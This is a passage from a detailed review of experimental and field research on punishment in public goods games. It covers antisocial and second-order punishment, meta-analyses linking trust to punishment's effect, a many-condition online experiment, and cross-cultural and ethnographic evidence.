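| | Contribution, rounds 1–15 | Contribution, rounds 16–30 | Earnings, rounds 1–15 | Earnings, rounds 16–30 | Points per player, rounds 1–15 | Points per player, rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.9 | 4.5 | 23.5 | 22.7 | – | – |
| One punishment stage | 12.3 | 14.8 | 23.6 | 27.7 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
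| Unlimited stages | 12.7 | 12.5 | 23.5 | 24.3 | 1.05 | 0.80 |

Unlimited stages of punishment sustained contributions about as well as a single stage, but cost players more. Each punishment point costs the punisher and the target 4 tokens in total, so in the second half of the game punishment cost the average player about 1.2 tokens a round with a single stage and 3.2 with unlimited stages. Earnings in the second half were significantly higher than without punishment when there was a single stage, as in the fifty-round experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton, but not when there were unlimited stages.

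Most of the continuing punishment came from two of the ten groups, whose members were in long feuds. Punishment paid off in the long run only when players could not trace it to anyone. The evidence is not strong enough to say that unlimited punishment is worse than a single stage, because earnings in those two versions did not differ significantly and another sample of ten groups might have contained more feuds or none.

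These results conflict less with Kamei and Putterman's than they appear to. Kamei and Putterman compared their versions with ordinary punishment, not with a game without punishment, and neither experiment found that full information with fixed labels significantly reduced contributions. Kamei and Putterman also point out that their participants had to decide again how much to contribute before they could continue a feud. This gives a free rider a chance to show that she has changed, and everyone else time to calm down. A team that works together every day is probably closer to this design, whereas neighbours who can put off a joint project while they argue are closer to the Melbourne design.

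On this evidence, responses to punishment do the most damage when punished players can retaliate immediately, know only what others did to them, and leave no record that anyone could use later. These responses do less damage when players can see and remember the whole pattern of punishment, provided that contributions resume before a feud develops.

Fu, Ji and colleagues (2017), in *Punishment Can Support Cooperation Even When Punishable*, add evidence that a second punishment stage need not harm cooperation. They compared games without punishment, with ordinary punishment, and with opportunities to punish people for punishing or for not punishing. The games with higher-order punishment improved cooperation as much as the game with a single punishment stage.

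### Whether people punish those who do not punish

Fu and colleagues found no evidence that players punished others for failing to punish. This is a problem for theories that rely on such punishment to solve the second-order free-rider problem. Cinyabuguma and colleagues had found that people who punished, whether they targeted low or high contributors, received more second-order punishment than people who had not punished anyone, which is the opposite of what those theories predict.

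Denant-Boemont and colleagues reported that members who had punished little received more punishment points, even after adjusting for their contributions. Kamei and Putterman found some cases that looked similar, but most could be explained as late punishment of free riders. A player who fears retaliation has a good reason to wait until the second stage to punish a free rider. If that free rider had not punished anyone, the player seems to be punishing her for failing to punish others.

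Martin, Jordan and colleagues (2019), in *When do we punish people who don't?*, found clearer evidence outside the public goods game. They used economic games with real payoffs and descriptions of everyday situations. In both, someone failed to punish a wrongdoer. Participants consistently punished observers for failing to punish the wrongdoer, but they punished victims less for this, and sometimes not at all.

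This distinction could reconcile the findings. In a public goods game, a free rider harms everybody else in the group, so a contributor who does not punish her is a victim, not an outside observer. Others may feel that the victim is entitled to let the matter go. The third parties in Newcastle and Sonipat were observers, and many of them punished others for being too lenient. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, also reports that the Turkana of Kenya disapprove of people who fail to punish and of people who punish irresponsibly. If Martin and colleagues' distinction explains the difference, uninvolved observers added to a public goods game should punish non-punishers, although Fu and colleagues found no such punishment without them. None of these experiments tested that prediction.

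### Limiting who can be punished

Groups can also forbid punishment of cooperators. In an experiment that Ertan, Page and Putterman published in 2009, groups of four voted from time to time on whether members could punish low, average or high contributors. Each member still decided whether to pay for any punishment that the vote allowed. According to Cinyabuguma and colleagues' summary of an early version, no group had a majority for allowing punishment of high contributors in any of 160 votes. Groups that allowed punishment of low contributors tended to have both high contributions and high earnings, and once a few groups in a session had chosen this rule, others followed.

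This is a much simpler remedy than second-order punishment, because nobody has to spend money restraining perverse punishers. Some of the success may be due to the kind of groups that chose the rule, since members who want to punish free riders are probably more cooperative to begin with. But the votes also suggest that even people who might punish a high contributor in anger may not want a rule that generally allows this. A majority vote also prevents a hostile minority from imposing such a rule.

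It is less clear how people would vote where punishing cooperators is common. By Suleiman and Samid's classification of the sixteen-city data, about four in five participants in Athens punished someone who had contributed at least as much as they had. They might still have voted to forbid such punishment, because a player can gain from a rule that also restricts her, but we can't tell from the American votes.

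Groups can also remove the people who do the damage. In another experiment by Cinyabuguma and colleagues, players could pay to vote to expel a member to a second group with lower returns. This raised average contributions and earnings, even counting the expelled members. Putterman and Ones instead sorted the players themselves. They observed how people contributed and punished in early rounds, then grouped similar people together without telling them. All groups except those with the lowest contributors and most perverse punishers did better after the sorting.

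Expulsion and sorting protect cooperators by separating them from the players who punish them, which is possible only if those hostile players are few enough to keep apart. Neither method necessarily makes the hostile players behave better. Expulsion also lets a majority remove generous members, and participants in Parks and Stone's experiment voted to expel some.

### Communication and production

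Players who cannot talk have to infer why somebody punished them. A free rider may take punishment as an insult when the punisher meant it as a request for a larger contribution. In 2016, Andrighetto and colleagues tested whether messages could prevent such misunderstandings in a game with counter-punishment. Groups stayed together, and each player kept the same label throughout. In some versions, players could ask for a particular contribution when they punished; in others, they had to send a message when they counter-punished; and one version combined both. Contributions were higher in all these versions than in one without messages.

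The result fits the earlier experiments on common-pool resources, in which fines worked far better once groups had talked. It also suggests another reason why counter-punishment was so damaging in Nikiforakis's experiment, where players could reply only with points. However, players in Andrighetto and colleagues' experiment could recognise one another from round to round, so messages might help less where players' labels keep changing.

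The way a group produces its public good may matter as much as the rules of punishment. In the standard game, a group benefits from every contributed token, whoever gives it. Fatas and Mateu (2015) compared this game with one in which the lowest contribution in the group determined what everyone received. They ran the experiment in southern Europe, where antisocial punishment tends to be common. Antisocial punishment undermined cooperation in the standard game, as it had in Athens. In the lowest-contribution game, the option to punish substantially raised both contributions and earnings, and participants punished less.

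A possible reason is that one low contributor can then waste the extra that everyone else gives. If three members give 20 tokens and the fourth gives 5, the group gets no more than if all had given 5. The low contributor cannot profit from the others' larger contributions unless she raises her own, and everyone can see whose contribution is limiting the group's return. People who punish cooperators in one kind of joint project may therefore not do so in another, even in the same city.

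## Meta-analyses and many-condition experiments

Most experiments on the rules of punishment varied one or two features and compared a few dozen groups at most. They cannot rank the features, because an experiment that adds a second punishment stage doesn't show how much a chat window would have helped. Researchers have tried to compare features in two ways. Meta-analyses pool existing experiments to find which features go with larger effects. Many-condition experiments vary many features at once, using the same procedure and source of participants throughout.

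### Average effects in published experiments

In *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (2011), Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange pooled 187 results, 154 on punishment and 33 on reward, from 76 papers. They expressed each result as *d*, the difference between average cooperation with and without the incentive, divided by the standard deviation. The average effect was 0.70 for punishment (95 per cent confidence interval 0.60 to 0.80) and 0.51 for reward, and the two did not differ significantly.

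In 83 of the 187 results the experimenter, not the other players, imposed the incentive, usually as a fine or a bonus, and in 70 it cost nothing to administer. Incentives worked better when someone had to pay for them, but about equally well whether the players or the experimenter imposed them. Punishment had a larger effect among partners than among strangers or in one-shot games.

Balliet and colleagues had predicted the effect of cost, reasoning that when a player gives up her own money to punish, others are more likely to believe that she cares about the group. The studies do not isolate that explanation, because most of the free punishments were fines from the experimenter, many of them in one-shot games in the Netherlands, whereas most of the costly ones came from other players in repeated games. A regression can separate cost from these other differences only to the extent that some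 studies combine them in other ways.

The effects also vary widely around these averages. The spread that the three psychologists estimated implies that about 90 per cent of the true effects of punishment lie between −0.2 and 1.6, so in some settings punishment has no effect on cooperation or reduces it. All of these figures measure effects on cooperation, not on earnings after the costs of punishment.

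### Trust in eighteen societies

Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*, examined only peer punishment in public goods games. They pooled 83 effect sizes from 33 papers, with 7,361 participants in 18 countries, to test two opposing hypotheses about trust.

One view is that punishment should help most where trust is low. People in a high-trust society already expect one another to contribute, so punishment costs them money and does little to raise contributions. In a low-trust society, people expect others to contribute only if they fear punishment, so the option to punish gives them a reason to expect more contributions. This reasoning goes back to Yamagishi's work in the 1980s.

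The second hypothesis is that punishment helps most where trust is high. Punishing is itself a public good, so each contributor has to count on others to do their share of the punishing. People who trust one another may also see punishment as a sincere attempt to uphold a norm, and feel guilty. Where trust is low, punishment may provoke anger and retaliation against cooperators.

Balliet and Van Lange measured trust with the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which ask whether most people can be trusted. They adjusted each country's score to the age of a typical student. A higher score in the table means more trust.

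| Country | Trust score | Average effect of punishment (*d*) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 166 | 1.12 | 1 |
| Switzerland | 123 | 1.04 | 10 |
| Saudi Arabia | 107 | −0.15 | 1 |
| Netherlands | 106 | 1.76 | 6 |
| China | 97 | 1.23 | 1 |
| Australia | 94 | 2.14 | 1 |
| Germany | 81 | 1.14 | 1 |
| South Korea | 75 | 1.64 | 1 |
| Italy | 70 | 1.60 | 1 |
| Ukraine | 61 | 0.08 | 1 |
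| United States | 59 | 0.81 | 15 |
| United Kingdom | 59 | 0.70 | 15 |
| Russia | 57 | 0.03 | 7 |
| Greece | 52 | −0.16 | 1 |
| Israel | 50 | 1.03 | 4 |
| Belarus | 48 | 0.55 | 1 |
| South Africa | 34 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Turkey | 9 | 0.33 | 1 |

The data supported the second hypothesis. The average effect was 1.28 in the nine most trusting countries and 0.40 in the other nine. Balliet and Van Lange averaged results that shared a control group, which left 69 results for a regression. Trust alone explained 11 per cent of the variation in these results, and it remained a significant predictor when they adjusted for group size, the number of rounds, whether groups stayed together, and several national indicators. National wealth also predicted larger effects, but not after they adjusted for democracy. Market competitiveness, wealth inequality and religious attendance were not significantly related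 to the effect.

The support is weaker than 69 results would suggest, because all results from one country share the same trust score. If each country counts once, the correlation between trust and the effect of punishment is about 0.41, or 0.50 using ranks, which is on the edge of statistical significance with eighteen countries. Nor is the analysis independent of the sixteen-city experiment, which supplied the only result for ten of the eighteen countries. Saudi Arabia is a clear exception, with the third-highest trust score and no benefit from punishment. (Respondents in different countries may also have different people in mind when a survey asks about "most people".)

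None of this evidence supports the idea that punishment works best where people distrust each other. To explain why punishment had weaker effects in low-trust societies, Balliet and Van Lange suggest that trust helps people enforce norms and that successful enforcement builds trust in turn. They measured the change in contributions but did not code who punished whom, so they could not check whether the effects were weaker because more people in those societies punished cooperators.

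### What pooling cannot settle

Researchers are more likely to publish an experiment in which punishment worked. A common check for this bias is the trim-and-fill method, which tests for a gap where small studies with weak (or strong) results should be, fills it with hypothetical studies, and recalculates the average. The two meta-analyses share many of their studies, yet the method adjusted their averages in opposite directions.

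| | Balliet and colleagues | Balliet and Van Lange |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of punishment (*d*) | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Studies that trim and fill added | 11 with larger effects | 12 with smaller effects |
| Effect after the correction | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The review *Punishment* takes the second result as a sign of publication bias. That may be right, but differences in study design could produce the same gap, and the method can't distinguish between the two explanations. Several of the largest samples, including the one-shot games in Russia, come from strangers designs with weak effects, while many small samples come from partners designs with strong effects.

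Country is also confounded with design. Six of the seven Russian results come from one-shot games in groups of three. The seventh, from the ten-round game in Samara, has an effect of 0.39, far above the Russian average of 0.03. Balliet and Van Lange adjusted for repetition, but they assumed that repetition has the same effect in every country. Countries can also be miscoded. The 2011 analysis listed Nikiforakis's experiments as Australian and the fifty-round experiment as Swiss, and the 2013 analysis moved both to the United Kingdom.

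Adding more studies does not remove these problems. *The Cooperation Databank*, a machine-readable collection of experiments published up to 2017, already holds 2,636 experiments from 78 societies. In *Institutions and Cooperation*, a 2024 meta-analysis, Jin, Spadaro and Balliet compared many structural features of social dilemmas, not just incentives. They found that sanctions (including rewards) and communication raised cooperation most. Cooperation was also higher where individual and group interests conflicted less. The evidence on group size and on partners versus strangers was inconsistent, and features such as payment and the order of decisions made no detectable difference.

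That ranking compares features by their effect on cooperation in general. It doesn't show whether communication makes *punishment* more worthwhile, since a group that can talk may cooperate well without punishment. Testing this requires four otherwise identical games, one with punishment, one with communication, one with both and one with neither, and few experimenters have run all four.

### One experiment with 360 conditions

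Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, made such comparisons for many features at once by describing a public goods game with fourteen parameters and sampling combinations of them.

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Group size | 2 to 20 players |
| Number of rounds | 1 to 30 |
| Contributions | Any amount, or all or nothing |
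| Framing | Coins start in the player's account (opt-in) or in the public fund (opt-out) |
| MPCR | 0.06 to 0.7 |
| Chat window | Yes or no |
| Others' earnings visible | Yes or no |
| Identity of punishers and rewarders revealed | Yes or no |
| Number of rounds announced | Yes or no |
| Punishment | Yes or no |
| Cost of a unit of punishment or reward | 1 to 4 coins |
| Punishment ratio | 1:1 to 1:4 |
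| Reward | Yes or no |
| Coins granted per coin spent on reward | 0.5 to 1.5 |

Each combination defined two games that differed only in whether players could punish. Players received 20 coins a round, stayed in the same group throughout, and always saw what each of the others had contributed.

The researchers collected the data in two waves. In the learning wave they ran 320 conditions once each, using a procedure that spread the combinations of features evenly over the whole range. A single game provides little evidence about its own condition, but hundreds of different games are a good basis for estimating how the features combine. In the validation wave they drew 20 new pairs at random, registered them in advance, and ran each condition 8 to 12 times. Altogether 7,100 people took part online and made 147,618 decisions.

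Comparing earnings across such different games requires a common scale. Ordinary efficiency does not provide one, because a group that contributes nothing scores 50 per cent if the experimenter doubles contributions but only 25 per cent if the experimenter quadruples them, although it behaved the same way in both. Alsobay and colleagues therefore use normalised efficiency:

**(group earnings − earnings if nobody contributed) ÷ (earnings if everybody contributed everything − earnings if nobody contributed)**

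Full cooperation without punishment scores 1 and complete free riding scores 0. The next table shows both measures for the worked example of four players with 20 tokens each.

| What happens in the round | Group total | Efficiency | Normalised efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 128 | 100% | 1 |
| One contributes 0, no points | 116 | 91% | 0.75 |
| The same, with 9 points for the free rider | 80 | 63% | 0 |
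| Nobody contributes | 80 | 63% | 0 |

The score can fall below 0 if a group punishes without cooperating, and rise above 1 if its members reward one another. (In one game, 15 players used the chat to agree that everyone would spend all their coins on rewards every round. They earned 27 times as much as full cooperation would have brought, and the researchers excluded the game as an outlier.)

### Higher contributions, lower earnings

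Punishment raised contributions and, on average, lowered earnings.

| | Learning wave, no punishment | Learning wave, punishment | Validation wave, no punishment | Validation wave, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, share of endowment | 73% | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| Normalised efficiency | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The drop in efficiency was significant in the learning wave (p = 0.005) and just short of significance in the validation wave (p = 0.056). It was about as large as the drop among Fehr and Gächter's partners in Zurich, whose efficiency, converted to the same measure, fell from roughly 0.39 to 0.31.

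These participants cooperated far more without punishment than students in the laboratory usually do. In the sixteen cities, the highest average contribution without punishment was 58 per cent of the endowment. The games themselves must be part of the reason, since many let players talk, started with the coins in the public fund, or multiplied contributions by a large factor. A group that already contributes 73 per cent without punishment has less to gain from it, because there is less free riding to correct.

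The averages combine very different outcomes. To get usable estimates from the learning wave, Alsobay and colleagues sorted its games into 20 clusters with similar features. Punishment lowered normalised efficiency in 15 of them. In one cluster it reduced efficiency from 0.78 to 0.44, a loss of 44 per cent, while in another it raised efficiency from 0.56 to 0.80, a gain of 43 per cent. Among the 20 pairs in the validation wave, the largest gain was 29 per cent, from 0.63 to 0.81, and the largest loss was again 44 per cent, from 0.72 to 0.40.

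The validation figures deserve more weight, because each compares repeated runs of one game. Only two of the learning clusters have an effect that differs significantly from zero on its own, and the cluster with the 44 per cent loss isn't one of them. The best and worst of twenty imprecise estimates will also look more extreme than the true effects. In the validation wave, about 37 per cent of the variation between estimates reflected real differences between games, and the rest was sampling error. Several tests still rejected the hypothesis that punishment had the same effect everywhere.

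Normalised efficiency can exaggerate losses. If the experimenter multiplies contributions by only 1.1, four players with 20 coins each gain a total of 8 coins from full cooperation. One punishment point that costs 1 coin and removes 3 then lowers normalised efficiency by 0.5, compared with 0.08 in the standard game. Some of the worst results may come from games in which there was little to gain by cooperating.

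### Predicting the effect in new games

If the differences between games are systematic, they should be predictable. Alsobay and colleagues trained five statistical models on the learning wave to predict groups' efficiency with punishment from the game's parameters and the efficiency groups had reached without punishment. The researchers then tested the models on the 20 new games and asked 500 laypeople and 53 academics to make the same predictions.

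The table shows the typical error in percentage points of ordinary efficiency. R² measures the improvement over always predicting the learning wave's average, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction.

| Forecast | Typical error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Best model (elastic net, a regression that shrinks weak effects) | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary regression | 5.2 | 0.38 |
| Average of the laypeople's forecasts | 6.4 | 0.05 |
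| Average of the experts' forecasts | 6.5 | 0.02 |
| The learning wave's average every time | 6.6 | 0 |
| Punishment changes nothing | 7.1 | −0.16 |

All five models outperformed both crowds, and none of the 553 people did better than the best model. The experts' failure to beat the models is striking after two decades of research on these games. Alsobay and colleagues conclude that people can know which features matter without knowing how they combine.

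I would not read the contest as a verdict on specialists, however.

Only six of the 53 academics had published on public goods games, the academics were not paid, and the median expert spent 29 seconds on each prediction. With 20 test games, the best model's advantage over the experts' average falls just short of statistical significance. One layperson was almost as accurate as the model. The elastic net was judged the best model by its results on the test games themselves, after two of the other models had done slightly better in cross-validation on the learning wave.

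### Which features mattered

The researchers tested which features the best model relied on by shuffling one feature at a time among the test games and measuring how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling whether players could chat raised the error by 60 per cent. The increase was 18 per cent for opt-in or opt-out framing, 11.5 per cent for the number of rounds, 4.6 per cent for the availability of rewards, and close to zero for the punishment ratio. Communication ranked first in all five models, but the order of the other features differed between them.

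Groups with punishment consistently did better if they could talk. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players used the chat to agree on what to contribute and whom to punish, which would reduce arbitrary and retaliatory punishment. Similarly, in the earlier experiments on common-pool resources, fines benefited only the groups that had talked.

The 60 per cent comes from a model that predicts efficiency *with* punishment. The model was trained on pairs in which a single game, a noisy measure, showed how the group did without punishment. Knowing that players could chat would therefore improve the prediction even if chat helped all groups equally, with or without punishment. Some of communication's importance probably reflects its general effect on cooperation, which Jin and colleagues also found, rather than a special effect on punishment.

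Other features helped or harmed depending on the rest of the game:

| Feature | When it helped groups with punishment | When it did not |
|---|---|---|
| More rounds | Players could chat, especially if they could not see others' earnings | Players could not chat |
| Opt-out framing | Players could contribute any amount | Contributions were all or nothing |

The first row seems to conflict with the fifty-round experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton, in which a longer game made punishment profitable without any chat. But their game was much longer than the 30-round maximum here, and their groups had only three members, so both results may be correct.

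When players could see each other's earnings, longer games and opt-out framing helped less, and opt-out framing did more harm in games where contributions were all or nothing. Players who see that free riders or non-punishers earn more may become less willing to punish. *Punishment* reports a similar result from an experiment by Nikiforakis, in which punished players were less likely to cooperate if they had seen others' earnings instead of their contributions.

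Nobody has a good explanation for the framing result, which surprised the researchers. The model estimated about a hundred terms from 150 pairs of games, so some of its interactions may reflect chance patterns in the learning data. Its success on new games is stronger evidence for the model as a whole than for any single term.

The small role of the punishment ratio is just as surprising, since experimenters have given it so much attention. In Balliet and Van Lange's data, four versions of an experiment by Nikiforakis and Normann, which varied how much a punishment point deducted, have effects on contributions ranging from 0.50 to 2.24. The model, however, predicts earnings. A harsher point deters more but also destroys more earnings, and the two effects may roughly cancel out. Alsobay and colleagues mention overfitting as another possible explanation. The result does not rule out that the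 ratio influences whom people punish.

The study appeared in *Science* in April 2026. The abstract, which Rand circulated in *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (2026), matches the preprint on the number of conditions, the number of participants and the range of effects. It lists communication, framing, contribution type, game length and visible outcomes as the most important factors, and omits rewards, which the preprint ranked sixth. MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) repeats that communication mattered about three times as much as any other factor. It also quotes Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, warning of "a large gap between these stylized games and real-world settings".

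### One population, many games

Unlike the sixteen-city experiment, which used the same game throughout, Alsobay and colleagues varied the game and kept the participant population much the same. They recruited more than nine in ten participants through Prolific, limiting recruitment there to fluent English speakers in the United States, Britain and Canada. Punishment lowered earnings on average, even though one would expect it to work best in this kind of population, since Boston and Nottingham were among the cities with the least antisocial punishment.

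Antisocial punishment could be part of the reason, but the preprint and its supplement do not analyse it. The researchers have made the individual decisions available, so others can count how often antisocial punishment happened. They would need to take care with the all-or-nothing games, because the only prosocial punishment possible in them is a contributor punishing a non-contributor.

Such a count could show whether chat protects cooperators or only raises contributions, and whether players attack high contributors more when they can see everyone's earnings. It could not show whether the same features would matter in Athens or Muscat, where chat might help players agree to leave contributors alone or help those who resent high contributors to organise. Alsobay and colleagues cite recent evidence that an experiment's design may affect results more than its population does, but note that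 hardly anyone has studied how the two interact. They trained their model on data from a single population and expect its predictions to be less accurate elsewhere.

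## Field studies and small-scale societies

Nearly all the punishers described so far have been students or online volunteers who paid to harm strangers through a computer. Researchers have also taken simple games to villages, farms and foraging camps to find out whether people there behave the same way, and have studied how people deal with offenders when no experimenter gives them a way to punish.

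### Games in fifteen populations

In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), Henrich, McElreath and colleagues ran two games with 1,762 adults in 15 populations. These included Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Tsimane horticulturalists in Bolivia, wage workers in Accra and, for comparison, Americans in Missouri and students at Emory University. The stake was a day's local wage. Neither game was a public goods game, so the results are better evidence of people's willingness to punish than of whom they would punish in a group.

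In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of the stake. If the second player rejects the offer, both get nothing, so she gives up her share to punish the first. In the third-party game, an onlooker watches one player divide the stake with another. The onlooker starts with an amount equal to half the stake and can spend a fifth of this to punish the divider, who loses the usual three times what she spends.

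In every population, people punished more often as the offer fell further below half, but populations differed greatly in how many people punished. In five populations, fewer than 15 per cent of people rejected an offer of a tenth of the stake, compared with more than 60 per cent in four others. When a divider gave nothing, about 28 per cent of Tsimane and Hadza onlookers punished, compared with more than 90 per cent among the Gusii and Maragoli, two farming peoples in Kenya. The students in the sixteen cities differed much less in how hard they punished free riders, perhaps because the experimenters had recruited similar people.

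In six of the 14 non-student populations, some people also rejected offers of more than half, and did so more often as the offers became more generous. In two populations, about half or more refused the entire stake. These rejections are the closest these games come to antisocial punishment, but they resemble it only loosely. Someone who rejects 80 per cent gives up 80 to take 20 from the other player, and someone who rejects 100 per cent takes nothing, because the other player had kept nothing. Neither can be trying to get ahead of the other player. Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion does not explain these rejections either, since a player with a β below 1 prefers even a very unequal split in her favour to nothing.

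The receiver may be refusing the debt that comes with a large gift, and a public goods game creates no such debt. Henrich and colleagues think confusion is an unlikely explanation, and all their players had answered at least two test questions in a row correctly. Other researchers have found the same refusals in Russia, where antisocial punishment is common, and in China, where students in Chengdu punished antisocially less than students in most other cities.

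### Markets, religion and community size

In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, 2010), much the same team used largely the same experiments to ask why populations differed. They measured market integration as the share of a household's calories that it bought instead of growing, hunting or fishing. Offers were 2 to 3.4 percentage points higher for each increase of 20 percentage points in this share. Christians and Muslims also offered more in the ultimatum game than people who practised a local religion or none. The religious difference is tentative, because the comparison group was small and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for continent.

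People in larger communities punished more. The researchers estimate that the most common choice in the third-party game is to punish nobody in a community of 50 people, and to punish every offer below half in a community of 5,000. They had predicted this, reasoning that a bad reputation deters people strongly where everyone knows everyone else but only weakly among thousands. If they are right, people learn to punish strangers in societies that need it, and students' behaviour in Zurich or Boston is a poor guide to human nature.

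Frank Marlowe, Colette Berbesque and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about third-party punishment in 2008, but they used data from 12 of the same populations, so the two papers are not independent. The pattern also has clear exceptions. The Gusii and Maragoli communities averaged about 4,000 people and punished a great deal, but the Samburu community (2,000 people) and Isanga village in Tanzania (1,500) were among the five populations that rarely rejected very low offers.

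Evidence from outside these games on community size and punishment is mixed. *Cross-Societal Variation in Norm Enforcement Systems* (Molho, De Petrillo and colleagues) reviews 28 studies that compared punishment in at least two societies. In one of them, children aged five to eight who lived in larger communities were less likely to correct a peer who broke the rules of a game. Another, *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (Garfield and colleagues, 2023), used ethnographic descriptions of 131 societies. Community size had little to do with whether these societies used physical, material or reputational punishment, though larger communities were slightly more likely to have executions.

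The anonymity of the games may matter most in the smallest communities. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, quoted in The Psychologist, was wary of the 2006 results because people in small groups where everybody knew each other would hardly ever have punished anonymously. A Hadza forager who doesn't punish a selfish stranger in a game might still act against a selfish neighbour.

### Guala's challenge

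Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity*, objects more broadly that no one has shown that paying to punish free riders sustains cooperation outside the laboratory. He accepts that experiments measure real motives, and that people get angry at free riders and will pay to hurt them. But he argues that running the games in villages does not solve the problem, because villagers can still respond only in the ways the experimenter allows.

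He therefore turned to the records of anthropologists and historians. Polly Wiessner collected 171 episodes of punishment among the Ju/'hoansi, foragers in Botswana. In 8 per cent, the punishers suffered a bad consequence, such as a broken relationship, but none of these cases concerned free riding or a failure to share. Only 2 per cent of the episodes involved a physical confrontation, and nobody was seriously hurt.

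Guala also retells a case that Colin Turnbull observed among the Mbuti of central Congo, who hunt by driving animals into a line of nets. A man named Cephu secretly set his net in front of the others and caught the first animal. The rest of the group mocked him, one of the leaders invited him to leave if he thought himself too important for them, and they took all his meat. That evening someone brought him food. Cephu could not retaliate against so many people. The group ate the meat it took from him, whereas punishment in a public goods game destroys whatever it takes from the target.

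In villages in the Italian Alps, written charters governed the common pastures from about 1200 to 1800. Guards fined people who broke the rules and kept a third of each fine, so they could profit from punishing. Guala concludes that groups usually limit what an individual loses by punishing, either by acting together or by paying the punisher. Where individuals do take revenge at a loss to themselves, often over adultery, it tends to break communities apart. He sees the laboratory experiments on counter-punishment as support for this.

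In reply to Guala, Simon Gächter argued that effective punishment should be rare, because people who expect it behave well. In the fifty-round experiment, players used 14.2 per cent of their opportunities to punish in the first half and 5.1 per cent in the second, and the median group stopped punishing by round 19. An observer who arrived late would have seen full cooperation and no punishment. Guala accepts that this could happen, but answers that a lack of observed punishment is not evidence for it either.

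Samuel Bowles and three coauthors cited cases in which punishers suffered serious harm. Among the Aranda of central Australia, elders sometims sent young men to execute a wrongdoer, and in two recorded cases the wrongdoer's relatives killed the executioners. Guala replied that the community had decided on these punishments, and that nobody had measured whether they helped cooperation more than they harmed it. Christopher Boehm found reports of capital punishment in 24 of 50 foraging societies. The most common reason was that the person had intimidated the group, especially through sorcery. Theft and cheating over meat were each reported as a reason in only one society.

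Joseph Henrich and Maciej Chudek agreed with Guala that individual, uncoordinated punishment does not uphold norms in small-scale societies, but denied that they or their collaborators had ever claimed it did. The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests, since both think people have a motive to punish and that groups usually organise punishment. They differ over how much punishers sacrifice, which ethnographers have rarely recorded. Guala says little about antisocial punishment, but he notes that coordinating punishment tends to reduce it. If a group has to agree before anyone punishes, a single resentful member can do little to a generous one.

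### Rules for punishers among the Turkana

The Turkana of northern Kenya provide the most detailed evidence of how a group can control its punishers. They number about a million and have little central authority. A few hundred men at a time join raids to take cattle from neighbouring peoples, and each faces about a 1 per cent risk of being killed. If a man deserts or hangs back, the men of his age group may beat or fine him.

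Mathew described to Turkana adults hypothetical warriors who had seen, or believed they had seen, someone act as a coward on a raid. Mathew asked whether each warrior had done wrong and whether the respondents would criticise him, punish him, refuse to help him or refuse to marry into his family. Respondents disapproved of a warrior who did nothing, but they disapproved more of one who punished too harshly or punished an innocent man. They were also more likely to condemn a warrior who punished alone without consulting others, or who punished without belonging to the group responsible for doing so.

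The same respondents disapproved much more of a warrior who retaliated after a deserved punishment than of one who retaliated after an undeserved one. Players in the most cooperative of Kamei and Putterman's groups seemed to make the same distinction. A Turkana man who attacked a brave warrior out of envy would presumably count as punishing an innocent person, although Mathew did not ask about envy.

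All of this concerns what people said about hypothetical cases. Mathew heard of no incident of anyone punishing a man for failing to punish. She suggests that such men may be hard to identify, or that milder consequences are enough to make people comply.

Mathew also suggests that informal rules about punishing decay where police and courts take over, which could explain why antisocial punishment is common in laboratories. The sixteen-city results do not fit this well, because students punished antisocially less in countries with a stronger rule of law. Her explanation might still work for countries whose states are strong enough to weaken the old rules but too weak to replace them, but nobody has tested this.

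### Litter on a station platform

When Guala wrote his article, he knew of no experiment on costly punishment in an everyday setting where people did not know they were being studied. Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis published one in 2012. They had actors break everyday norms in the main underground station in Athens, a city where student players had punished cooperators heavily. A minority of passengers reprimanded the actors.

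*Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) reports later experiments in Cologne, in which women dropped either an empty coffee cup or a large bag of rubbish near a passenger standing alone. In half the cases, the woman spilled some books a few seconds later, which gave the passenger a chance to punish her by not helping.

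| Passenger's reaction | Cup | Bag of rubbish |
|---|---|---|
| Reprimanded her (no books spilled) | 18.6% | 21.0% |
| Reprimanded her (books spilled) | 11.0% | 7.8% |
| Helped with the books | 13.0% | 11.8% |

In an experiment the same team published in 2014, 42.9 per cent of passengers at the same station helped a woman who had not littered. About 30 fewer passengers in every 100 helped her when she had littered, while only about 9 in 100 reprimanded her when they could also withhold help. Passengers therefore punished littering more often by withholding help than by confronting her.

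Passengers did not punish the larger violation more, although people surveyed at the station said that the bag bothered them more than the cup and deserved a stronger reprimand. In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, players spent more than twice as much on punishing large shortfalls as on small ones. With about 100 passengers in each condition, the researchers would almost certainly have detected a difference that large, but they could have missed one of a few percentage points.

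Fear of retaliation may explain the result. Among survey respondents who would have been bothered but would not have said anything, 53.7 per cent gave this reason for the cup and 67 per cent for the bag. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.049), and people may prefer to say they are afraid than admit they are indifferent. Still, it suggests that the risk of retaliation depends on who is being punished, which the standard game leaves out because a punishment point costs the same whoever receives it.

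If people expect the worst offenders to be the most likely to strike back, generous people should be the safest to attack. The experiment in Cologne cannot show whether anyone would attack generous people, because its actors only broke norms. A test would need an actor who visibly did more than her share, for instance by clearing up other people's litter, and would measure whether bystanders were less willing to help her afterwards.

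### Gossip and avoidance

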